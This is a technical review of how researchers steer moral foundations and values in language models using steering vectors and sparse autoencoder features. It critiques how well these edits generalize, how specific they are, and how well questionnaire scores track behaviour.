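# Editing moral features in language models with sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, and how far the effects generalize

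## How a moral feature is found and changed

Activation editing methods change what a language model does by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used them on sentiment, refusal and truthfulness, and more recently on moral judgment. They look for an internal pattern associated with, say, concern about suffering, strengthen or weaken it, and check whether the model's moral judgments change. If they do, the pattern is probably part of how the model reaches those judgments rather than a by-product. These methods are also practical, because an edit takes far less computation than retraining and whoever runs the model can switch it off.

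The moral terms in this work come from psychology and philosophy. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into five types: care (dislike of others' suffering), fairness (justice, rights and opposition to cheating), loyalty (allegiance to one's group), authority (respect for legitimate leaders and traditions) and sanctity (purity and avoidance of degradation). Questionnaires measure how much weight a person gives each. Some psychologists reject this division and hold that all five reduce to perceived harm.

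Deontology judges an act by the rule or duty it follows. On a strict version, a promise binds even when breaking it would do more good, and killing an innocent person is wrong whatever it prevents. Utilitarianism judges an act by the welfare it produces, counting everyone's welfare equally, so a lie that spares great suffering and does little harm is right. The two theories agree about most everyday cases, but for different reasons, so a change in a model's verdict is weak evidence that an edit has changed the theory behind the verdict.

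### The residual stream and the linear representation hypothesis

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, called its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream equals the token's embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream holds 4,096 numbers per token.

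Editing uses this additive design. When a researcher adds a vector after layer 15, it becomes part of the total that every later layer receives, just as layer 15's own output does.

To choose which vector to add, researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space, and that a concept's strength is how far the activation extends along its direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the directions and z(x) lists the concept strengths, only a few of which are nonzero for any one text. The related superposition hypothesis holds that networks fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If that is right, pushing the activation along one direction also pushes it slightly along many others,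 so we should expect some side effects from any edit.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false because some language models represent, for instance, the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral. The weak version is very hard to refute, and evidence that one feature is a direction in one model gives little reason to expect the same of another feature or model. Whether a concept appears linear also depends on how it is described. Linear classifiers applied to the activations of a model trained on the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. A moral concept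 could easily be linear under one description and not under another.

Steering also requires more than being able to read a concept from an activation. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of the curve (t, cos t, sin t). The first coordinate is t itself, so a linear method can read t perfectly. But the curve is a helix, and a fixed step along the first axis leaves it. A proof connects the reading and steering versions of the hypothesis, but Lee and colleagues point out that it covers only a model's last layer, and researchers mostly steer at earlier layers.

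### Dense vectors

The usual way to make a steering vector is the difference in means. One collects a set A of texts that show the concept and a set B that do not, runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream h at one layer, averages, and subtracts:

v = (mean of h over A) − (mean of h over B)

Then, while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv

where a positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative α away from it. Because v comes directly from averaged activations and no dictionary of features is involved, it is a dense vector. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, build one for each moral foundation from just over 200 one-sentence scenarios, reading the activation at the last token and scaling the result to length 1. The contrast set B holds either scenarios from the other foundations or breaches of mere social convention in the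 same format.

The subtraction cancels what the two sets share and keeps any average difference between them, including unintended ones. Yu and colleagues checked two likely unintended differences, length and sentiment. Average length was similar across categories, at 12 to 15 words. Sentiment varied more. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average was +0.21 for loyalty scenarios, −0.19 for authority and +0.01 for social conventions. As the researchers conclude, this rules out a single "negativity" direction behind all five vectors, but the loyalty vector may still partly encode positive sentiment.

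Researchers also have to choose which layer to steer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths, which took 110 steered runs for every behaviour. They then tested a shortcut that ranks layers by d′, the distance between the two sets' means along v divided by their typical spread. Across five behaviours, including sycophancy, and three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the gain from the full search. The tests were multiple-choice, and none of the behaviours was a moral one. When a steering search covers this many settings, the best one will look good partly by luck unless the final score comes from held-out questions, which played no part in building or tuning the edit. Hundia and colleagues kept a set of such questions.

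### Sparse autoencoder features

For a dense vector the researcher has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, without any labels, to rewrite activations as sums of entries from a large learned dictionary. In the form used by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder computes how active each feature i is on an activation x, and a decoder rebuilds x from the active features:

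fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector wᵢ determines when the feature fires, and dᵢ, its decoder direction, is what the feature contributes to the residual stream. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second produces sparsity by penalizing active entries. A dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless mixtures. The sparsity penalty steers training towards entries that each account for a recurring feature of text, which people can often name.

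Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The moral experiments use smaller dictionaries. Yu and colleagues used one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with about 131,000 features, 64 of them active per token.

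Feature steering comes in three forms. The simplest adds a multiple of the decoder direction, exactly as with a dense vector: x′ = x + c dᵢ. Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value a. In the recipe of Templeton and colleagues, one sets aside the reconstruction error x − x̂, changes the single activation, decodes, and puts the error back. Everything but one term then cancels, leaving

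x′ = x + (a − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Setting the feature to zero is the case a = 0. The table shows an example with a decoder direction of length 1, for one token where the feature's activation is 3 and another where the feature is inactive.

| Operation | Change where activation is 3 | Change where inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 times the direction | +5d | +5d |
| Clamp at 8 | +5d | +8d |
| Set to zero | −3d | none |

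Removing a feature has no effect on text where the feature was inactive, while clamping it high changes every token. Clamping it at a negative value goes further than removal by pushing the activation in the opposite direction. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) uses a related operation on features for particular languages. It replaces the activation x with x′ = x − (d · x)d, where d is a direction of length 1. This deletes everything along d, including what other features contributed.

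Clamping a feature usually has a noticeable effect only at extreme values. Templeton and colleagues mostly worked between −10 and 10 times a feature's highest observed activation. They suspect that a single feature must be clamped this strongly because it normally fires alongside several related ones. At 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely. Yu and colleagues' "feature" edit instead adds the combined direction of ten SAE features, so its success can't be credited to any single feature.

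### How a feature comes to be called moral

The features in an SAE are identified only by number, so researchers name each one using three kinds of evidence: the texts that activate it, the angle between its decoder direction and a moral vector, and how the language model's output changes when they edit the feature.

Yu and colleagues start from the angle. For each foundation they compute the cosine

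cos(dᵢ, v) = (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

and keep the ten features with the highest values at each layer they examined. Then they look at activating texts. They ran 50,000 web documents through the model, collected the passages on which each chosen feature fired most strongly, and had GPT-5.1 describe the common pattern, with instructions to assign a moral foundation only on strong evidence. Some descriptions fit well, such as the two care features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for physical suffering and emotional distress. Others are closer to topics than to values. An "authority" feature in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds to mentions of governments and national leaders, which a text can contain without respecting either. For loyalty the procedure gave no confident label at all, though the cosine had duly returned its ten features. Yu and colleagues put this down to the small sample of documents.

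The three kinds of evidence can disagree because they depend on different parts of the autoencoder and the language model, and the training objective does not require them to match. The encoder weights wᵢ determine which texts activate the feature. The cosine depends on the decoder direction dᵢ and the moral vector, so any flaw in the moral vector affects it. The effect on output depends on how all the later layers process dᵢ once it is in the residual stream.

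In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested whether the features that respond to a concept in the input also steer the output toward it, using two Gemma 2 models. They scored each feature on the words its decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is high if the feature also activates on those words, and the output score is high if amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") makes those words more likely. Few features scored high on both. One early-layer feature activated on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero; amplifying it did nothing until the text broke down into "school school school". A late-layer feature for hair had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. On two test prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how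 active a feature was and how much removing it affected the output.

A label can also describe a feature's effect correctly at one steering strength and incorrectly at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was labeled as AI self-disclaimer ("as an AI, I don't have feelings") based on the texts that activate it. Steering in the negative direction cut disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%, as expected from the label. It also made every answer speak as a collective "we", up from 6%, which the label gives no reason to expect. The prose remained as varied as the unsteered model's. A similar switch in Qwen3-1.7B was less clear-cut because most of the steered text had begun to repeat itself.

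None of these cases involves a moral feature, but a feature labelled "care" is built the same way and could mislead in the same way. Activation counts are a particularly poor guide without a control. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wong and colleagues found that nearly all the features that fired consistently on text in a given language also fired on random strings of tokens, leaving fewer than five per language. The social-convention scenarios of Yu and colleagues provide a similar control for moral features. Cosine similarity also seems useful. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by activation statistics alone is suboptimal for steering, and that closeness to a classifier's direction helps. Still, only the output test directly checks whether an edit has the effect its label suggests, and some researchers now use it to select features.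 *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shortlists features by how much more often they fire on task prompts than on neutral ones, then discards any that barely shift the output probabilities. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), part of a dispute over whether SAEs are worth using for steering at all, Jørgensen and Hansen filter features by the output score of Arad and colleagues.

### Dose

The effect of a given steering strength, such as α = 10, depends on the norm of the residual stream, which varies greatly between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average norms of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. Adding a vector of norm 10 is a change of 0.6% in the first model and 29% in the last. A more useful measure is the dose, which is the norm of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's usual norm. If the stream's norm is 50 and v has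 norm 1, a dose of 0.2 means α = 0.2 × 50 = 10. If v is also at right angles to the activation, this dose turns the activation by about 11 degrees and barely lengthens it.

Yu and colleagues set their strengths this way and stop at ±0.20 to keep general ability intact. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) injects vectors at a dose of 1, the layer's full median norm. In that study, a second network only has to put the injected concept into words, so the steered model need not write anything sensible. When a study leaves v at its natural length, as Hundia and colleagues do, calculating the dose requires first multiplying α by ‖v‖. Clamping also needs a conversion, because the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was.

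The dose alone does not fully specify an edit, because studies also differ in which tokens they change. Yu and colleagues edit only the last token of a question, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen edit every token of the prompt and answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the residual stream vectors were shorter while the model was writing, with a length of about 840 against 1,577 over the prompt, so the same coefficient was nearly twice the dose during the answer. The direction of the edit also matters at equal dose. Suppressing three features together in that model filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder codes instead of content, while random directions that distorted the stream by about the same amount did so in 6 of 2,400.

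### What "generalize" can mean

The least demanding test of generalization is whether an edit built and tuned on some prompts works on differently worded prompts of the same kind. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen reran their Qwen sweep on eight held-out prompts. Before any edit, disclaimers appeared in 23% of answers, compared with 88% on the original prompts, and they again became less common in both directions of the sweep.

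An edit may also carry over to another questionnaire. Yu and colleagues build their vectors from scenarios and test them on a moral foundations questionnaire, then on a survey of general values and a question about political views. Success on the last two is harder to explain by shared phrasing. But all three tests use a logit readout, which computes a score from the probabilities of fixed answer tokens without the model writing anything. On a five-point item, the score is the average rating weighted by probability. If a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, it scores 3.5. If a probability of 0.1 then shifts from rating 3 to rating 5, the score rises to 3.7, although 4 is still the most likely answer.

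A change in multiple-choice scores may not carry over to free text, or from free text to what a model does when it has a task to carry out. Hundia and colleagues cite earlier work in which vectors built from answer letters had limited effect on open-ended writing. When they built new vectors from free text, their shortcut for choosing layers still recovered a median of 90 to 100% of the best gain. However, their predictions of which individual answers would respond to steering became unreliable, even though the same approach had worked in multiple choice for the better-separated behaviours.

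Adversarial prompts are an even harder test because people write them to defeat the edit. An argument, a role-play or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) adds its own content to the residual stream that the edit changes, and a small, fixed edit may not outweigh it.

The last sense is whether an edit lasts. The software that runs the model applies the steering vector, so anyone who loads the weights without that software gets the original model. The edit also has to keep working as a conversation gets longer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so afterward the old vector may no longer correspond to the same concept. Yu and colleagues found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant made care more distinct from social convention in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five moral foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. A vector made before such training should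 therefore be retested after it.

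## Steering the five moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues steered fourteen models with their dense vectors for the five moral foundations. The models were Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version and an "Instruct" version trained further as an assistant. In four of them, they also steered along SAE features. They measured the effects with a moral questionnaire, so their results mainly concern how a model rates moral statements, and conclusions about moral behaviour need a further argument.

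### The vignettes and the score

The vectors start from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes that psychologists wrote for people to judge. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of a teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway, for care, and a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam, for fairness. In its example for the social-norm category, which serves as the contrast, someone uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one, which is odd but harmless. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini expand each category to between 216 and 242 vignettes, and experts reviewed the results. In a check with 39 raters, mostly PhD students, the original vignettes averaged 3.45 out of 5 for wrongness and the generated ones 3.31, close enough to pass the researchers' equivalence test.

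These scenes show people violating a value, so the care vector points from eccentric behaviour towards cruelty. Adding it should put the model in a state more like the one that follows reading about someone being hurt. This plausibly raises the model's ratings of statements about compassion, since most text that mentions harm also disapproves of it. But the vector encodes whether care is at stake, not how much care weighs against other values. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that the care vector changes how care-related the answers are rather than whether the model leans towards care and fairness over loyalty and authority.

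The questionnaire is the MFQ-2, a revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire on which people rate statements from 1 to 5. The score is the probability-weighted average rating. For example, steering might change the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 from 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.02, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.38. The score would rise from 3.70 to 4.07, but someone who always received the most likely answer would see a 4 in both cases.

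### Slopes and the choice of layer

For each foundation and layer, Yu and colleagues steered at seven doses from −0.20 to +0.20 and fitted a straight line to the score changes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each unit of length added along the care vector raised the care score by 0.239 points. The slopes were 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. If the fitted lines hold at those lengths, the rise of 0.37 in the example above would take a vector of length 1.5 for care and 9 for authority.

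Of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, 68 responded linearly. The exceptions were care and authority in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an arbitrary direction could often pass the same test. A combination passes if, in at least one layer, the line slopes upward and explains at least 90% of the variation across the seven doses. A network computes a mostly smooth function, so a small push in almost any direction will change the score along a nearly straight line, and the slope only has to be positive in one of dozens of layers. Steering with random directions under the same procedure would show how often this happens, but Yu and colleagues report no such runs. The p-values can't replace this control, because they treat seven deterministic scores as noisy measurements.

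Luck has probably also inflated the size of the slopes, because the researchers selected the layer with the steepest slope on the MFQ-2 for each combination and then reported that same slope, without using held-out statements. They did avoid favouring late layers, where the residual stream is larger, by ranking layers by points per unit of length rather than per unit of dose. Selecting for the strongest result is common. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often pick the candidate vector with the strongest or most interpretable effect. One could easily reduce the inflation by choosing the layer on half the items and reporting the slope on the other half. Xu and Sun (2026) did something similar in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, fixing their settings on a few development situations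 before scoring any held-out ones.

### Loyalty and authority nearly coincide

Moral Foundations Theory groups care and fairness as "individualizing" values, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" values, which hold groups together. The fourteen models don't follow this grouping. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between two foundations by projecting texts about each onto the vector that contrasts them, then dividing the gap between the two sets of scores by the typical spread within a set. In twelve of the models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was far from all the other foundations.

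Loyalty and authority were close together in all fourteen models. Even at the layer that separated them best, the gap ranged from 0.06 in Mistral-7B-Instruct to 0.27 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, they overlap by about 97% at a gap of 0.07 and about 68% at a gap of 0.82.

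A vector named for loyalty might therefore work about as well for authority. The headline slopes can't show whether it does, because each one measures only how a vector moves its own foundation. Yu and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible for the similarity, since it rewards models for complying with instructions, and the fairness–loyalty–authority cluster is tightest in several Instruct models. Training of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because loyalty and authority are also close together in every base model.

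### SAE directions and their cost in capability

The SAE edit adds the sum of the decoder directions for a foundation's ten chosen features. Across four models and five foundations, the SAE direction had a steeper slope than the dense vector in 17 of 20 comparisons. A line fitted to all 20 points gives an SAE slope about 2.57 times the dense slope.

The advantage of SAE features was largest where the dense vectors were weakest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to subtracting the social-norm average when they built the dense vectors. If assistant training makes a model treat obedience as part of ordinary conduct, this subtraction also removes much of the authority signal, which individual SAE features may recover. This is reasonable, but a steeper slope could also come from a more disruptive edit that happens to favour high ratings.

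To measure general capability, the researchers tested steered models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, reading each answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D. Within the main dose range of ±0.20, dense vectors lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in nine of the eleven models tested. The largest drop was 2.25 points, in the base version of Mistral-7B. At doses of ±0.40, the largest drop was 5.20 points, in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

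One of the eleven models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, should not count as evidence of stability. It scored 26.45% before any steering, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so its score could hardly fall. The base version of the same model scored 76.25% in the SAE tests, so the Instruct model is unlikely to lack the knowledge. The readout probably failed because the Instruct model doesn't begin its answers with a bare letter. If so, its digit ratings are also suspect, and both of the failures among the 70 combinations came from this model.

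SAE directions lowered scores more in one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the drop was about 3.4 points at either end of the dose range. An earlier version of the paper gives three SAE slopes for this model, which allows a rough comparison between the steering effect and the drop in score.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense vector | SAE direction |
|---|---|---|
| Care slope | 0.239 | 0.523 |
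| Loyalty slope | 0.081 | 0.301 |
| Authority slope | 0.041 | 0.234 |
| MMLU change at dose −0.20 | −0.60 | −3.40 |
| MMLU change at dose +0.10 | 0.00 | −1.56 |
| MMLU change at dose +0.20 | −0.30 | −3.45 |

At equal dose, the SAE direction has 2.2 times the dense vector's effect on care, 3.7 times its effect on loyalty and 5.7 times its effect on authority, but it lowers MMLU by 6 to 12 times as much. Its effect per point of MMLU lost is therefore smaller for care and loyalty, and at best equal for authority. The doses don't have to be equal, however, and it seems fairer to compare MMLU losses at doses that produce the same effect. To match the dense vector at a dose of 0.20, the SAE direction needs a dose of roughly 0.09 for care, 0.05 for loyalty and 0.04 for authority. At +0.10 it lost 1.56 points, against 0.30 for the dense vector at +0.20, so it is still worse for care. At −0.05 it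 lost 0.17 points, against 0.60 for the dense vector at −0.20, so it may be slightly better for loyalty and authority.

That last difference is about nine questions out of 2,000. The unsteered baselines in the two sets of runs differ by far more (62.90% and 65.20%), so the test conditions were not identical. The earlier version also describes the SAE edit as clamping rather than adding a summed direction. The comparison therefore supports only the modest conclusion that, in this model, the steeper SAE slopes aren't a general advantage once capability is counted.

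In the other three models, the SAE directions lower scores by at most 1.3 points, and by almost nothing in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a steeper slope there would be a real gain. But dense vectors typically had the steeper slopes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the earlier version of the study, while in the current version they can have the steeper slope for at most three of the five foundations. Because the ranking changed between versions, it isn't a reliable guide for a new model.

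### Transfer to Schwartz values and political ideology

Yu and colleagues also tested whether steering carries over to questionnaires outside Moral Foundations Theory. They used a 21-item survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, and a single question that asks for political views on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The foundation vectors encode only whether a foundation is present, so the researchers built a new dense vector for this test by subtracting the average for authority vignettes from the average for care vignettes. Based on research on people, a push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make political views more liberal.

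The Schwartz test is better than the main one in two ways. The researchers chose the layer using the MFQ-2 and kept it fixed, so the Schwartz results don't come from searching for the layer that works best on the Schwartz items. They also subtracted the model's average rating from each Schwartz score, so a vector that raised every rating equally would not change these scores.

The Schwartz scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, or 76%. These cases overlap heavily because they cover six outcomes in each of fourteen models, and one of the six, "self-transcendence", is the average of universalism and benevolence. Counting each model once, self-transcendence rose in 10 of 14 and the opposing cluster, "conservation", fell in 11 of 14. If each direction were equally likely, results at least this strong would occur by chance about 9% and 3% of the time, respectively. Some of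 the effects counted as successes are also tiny, such as a benevolence slope of +0.001 in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest dose would raise self-transcendence by about 0.07 of a rating point and lower conformity by about 0.24.

Four models, including three Qwen2.5 base models, moved as predicted on all seven outcomes. The base version of Mistral-7B moved the wrong way on all seven, even though it had passed the linearity test for every foundation on the MFQ-2.

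Steering moved political ideology in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to assistant training, which discourages models from taking political positions, and to the noisiness of measuring ideology with a single item. Assistant training could explain why the Qwen2.5 Instruct models' answers did not change at all, but not why the base versions of Llama-3.1, which have had no such training, became more conservative when steered towards care.

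### Persona prompts and steering in Norwegian

A smaller study compared steering with describing a person to the model. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave an older version of the questionnaire to six open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared the scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians. They used the same kind of expected-rating readout, with digits from 1 to 6, and checked whether it measured anything.

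Andersen and Dichas's attention check used two control items, one that an attentive reader should rate low and one they should rate high. Only Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B did as well as people. The other three models had average scores close to the human ones, but only because their ratings barely varied with the content of the question. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the scale so that 1 meant the strongest agreement, Qwen3-8B's probability of passing fell from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that it had been responding to the digits more than to their meaning.

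Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) found the same kind of problem in steering itself. They built dense vectors from questions on whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers lettered A to C, then reassigned the letters. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average effect followed the old letter more than the intended meaning under all five reassignments. On another set of social judgments, it followed the meaning more. The vectors of Yu and colleagues come from vignettes with no answer options, so they can't encode particular digits for this reason. They could still make high digits more likely in general, which testing with a reversed scale would reveal.

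In the Norwegian study, persona prompts had large effects. One persona described someone who cares most about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, and the other described someone who values loyalty, institutions and tradition. Andersen and Dichas added up how much each persona raised its own group of values relative to the other persona. The total was 32.6 points out of a possible 60 for Gemma, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. These scores partly measure reading comprehension, since the personas nearly state the answers.

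A more neutral persona described only a randomly selected Norwegian adult with somewhat more education than average and a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. It reduced the three models' distance from the Norwegian average by 44%, 62% and 77%, on a measure that counts a gap more heavily where people vary less. Andersen and Dichas had no second Norwegian sample to confirm this with. The persona also raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale to about 98%, so some of its effect may come from getting the model to answer the questionnaire properly.

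For activation steering, the researchers built each dense vector from a single pair of opposed sentences and added it to every token at layer 15, at a strength they had tuned on a different model. In Gemma, the loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity (sanctity) by 5.9, and lowered care and fairness by nearly 8 each. Some joint movement is expected, since loyalty and authority were the most strongly correlated pair among the Norwegian respondents (0.67). But the reversed vector, meant to push towards betrayal, also raised loyalty, by 1.0. A vector for care and fairness lowered care from 34.7 to 28.6. In the two Qwen3 models, the loyalty vector made the scores for all five foundations almost identical.

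The betrayal setting also cut Gemma's distance to the Norwegian average from 5.42 to 1.87, because it flattened a profile that had been too high on care and fairness. So closeness to a human average is weak evidence that an edit did what its name suggests.

Prompting clearly outperformed steering in this comparison, but the steering method was close to the simplest possible. Yu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of vignettes, searched for a layer, scaled the steering strength to each model and edited one token. Andersen and Dichas did none of these things, and they suggest that using a single pair of sentences plausibly caused the flattening. Their result is a reason for caution about vectors built from one pair, but it doesn't show how personas would compare with vectors built more carefully.

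### From questionnaire answers to moral behaviour

Even a well-controlled questionnaire only measures how a model rates statements. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested how well such ratings match choices. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, a longer Schwartz questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in situations taken from Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. On average, a model's questionnaire scores correlated with the values in its choices at only 0.32. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests, so a weak match isn't unique to models. The questionnaire was also more sensitive to rewording the prompt, which changed its scores by 9.3% on average, compared with 2.5% for the scenario choices. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites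 earlier criticism that survey answers are sensitive to wording and inconsistent with what models write freely.

The match is weaker still when models write their own answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits that language models actually have, such as refusing too often, and had 151 people rate 2,500 open-ended responses. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, though it reached 0.40 for verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models, even though its scenarios came directly from the questionnaire statements. Both studies concern personality and style more than morality. More specific questions may also improve prediction. In people, questionnaires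 about a particular act correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) sets out to test whether such questionnaires work better for models when given in the same conversation as the task.

All of these studies look at unsteered models, while a steering experiment compares one model before and after an edit. A vector could change a model's ratings and conduct together even if the two are nearly unrelated across models, but the low correlations mean that this needs testing. The direct test would be to apply the same foundation vectors while a model gives advice, and have raters who don't know which edit is active score the text for all five foundations. Xu and Sun ran a free-text test of this kind on vectors for two rival ethical theories, and both vectors changed the models' answers in much the same way.

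## Which other values move when one feature is changed

The slopes that Yu and colleagues report do not show how specific an edit is, that is, how far it moves its target without moving other values.

### Building a causal graph of seventeen values

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) amplified single SAE features in two small assistant models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, and scored the models on 17 values. The values come from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires, and each has more than 20 questions. Few of the values are moral in a narrow sense. They include empathy, but also aesthetic interest, uncertainty avoidance and "anxiety disorder". The model writes a short thought about each question and then answers yes or no. An answer in line with the value scores +1, one against it −1 and an unsure one 0. The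 model's score for the value is the average.

To get varied answers, the researchers had the models play 125 roles, each an invented person with a name, gender, job and personality type. They used 100 roles to build the graph and 25 to test it, with different questions for the two groups. They then took the 25 SAE features that were most active on the words "your values" in the instructions and multiplied each one's activation by 100 at those words, one feature at a time. Applying each edit to the 100 roles and an empty role gave 101 × 25 = 2,525 rows of data.

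They then ran the Peter-Clark algorithm, a standard method for inferring causes from correlations, which takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works as follows:

1. Link every value to every other. With 17 values, that makes 136 links.
2. Test each pair for a statistical association, and delete the link if there is none at the chosen significance level (0.05 here).
3. Test each remaining pair again while holding one neighbouring value constant, then two, and so on. If the association disappears, delete the link and note which values were held constant.
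4. Find every chain A–B–C in which A and C have no link. If the association between A and C disappeared without holding B constant, point both arrows at B.
5. Give the remaining links a direction wherever the opposite one would create a loop or another pair of arrows like those in step 4. Leave the rest undirected.

A common test for step 3 is the partial correlation

r(A,C given B) = (r_AC − r_AB r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

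Suppose understanding correlates with empathy at 0.6, empathy with sociability at 0.5, and understanding with sociability at 0.3. The numerator of the partial correlation between understanding and sociability, holding empathy constant, is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. Empathy therefore accounts for their whole association, and the link between them is removed. The correlations don't show whether understanding leads to sociability through empathy, sociability leads to understanding through empathy, or empathy causes both. Step 4 can determine the direction of some links because two independent causes of the same effect become associated when that effect is held constant.

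The arrows represent causes only if nothing outside the graph affects two of the values at once, but a role such as "energy manager" or an amplified feature can shift many values directly. Rows that share a role or a feature also aren't independent, so the significance test will probably leave too many links in the graph. It seems safer to treat the graph as a summary of which values tend to change together, and to judge it by its predictions.

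### How precise the edits were

For each value, Kang and colleagues selected the edits that changed its score on the test questions and counted how often the other values changed too. If the graph is right, those edits should also change the values downstream of that value and no others. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a second graph from Schwartz's theory of values and common sense.

| Model and edit | Kang graph: predicted to change | Kang graph: predicted to stay still | GPT-4o graph: predicted to change | GPT-4o graph: predicted to stay still |
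|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, SAE feature | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama3-8B-IT, SAE feature | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, role prompt | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama3-8B-IT, role prompt | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |

*Each figure is the share of values in that group whose score changed.*

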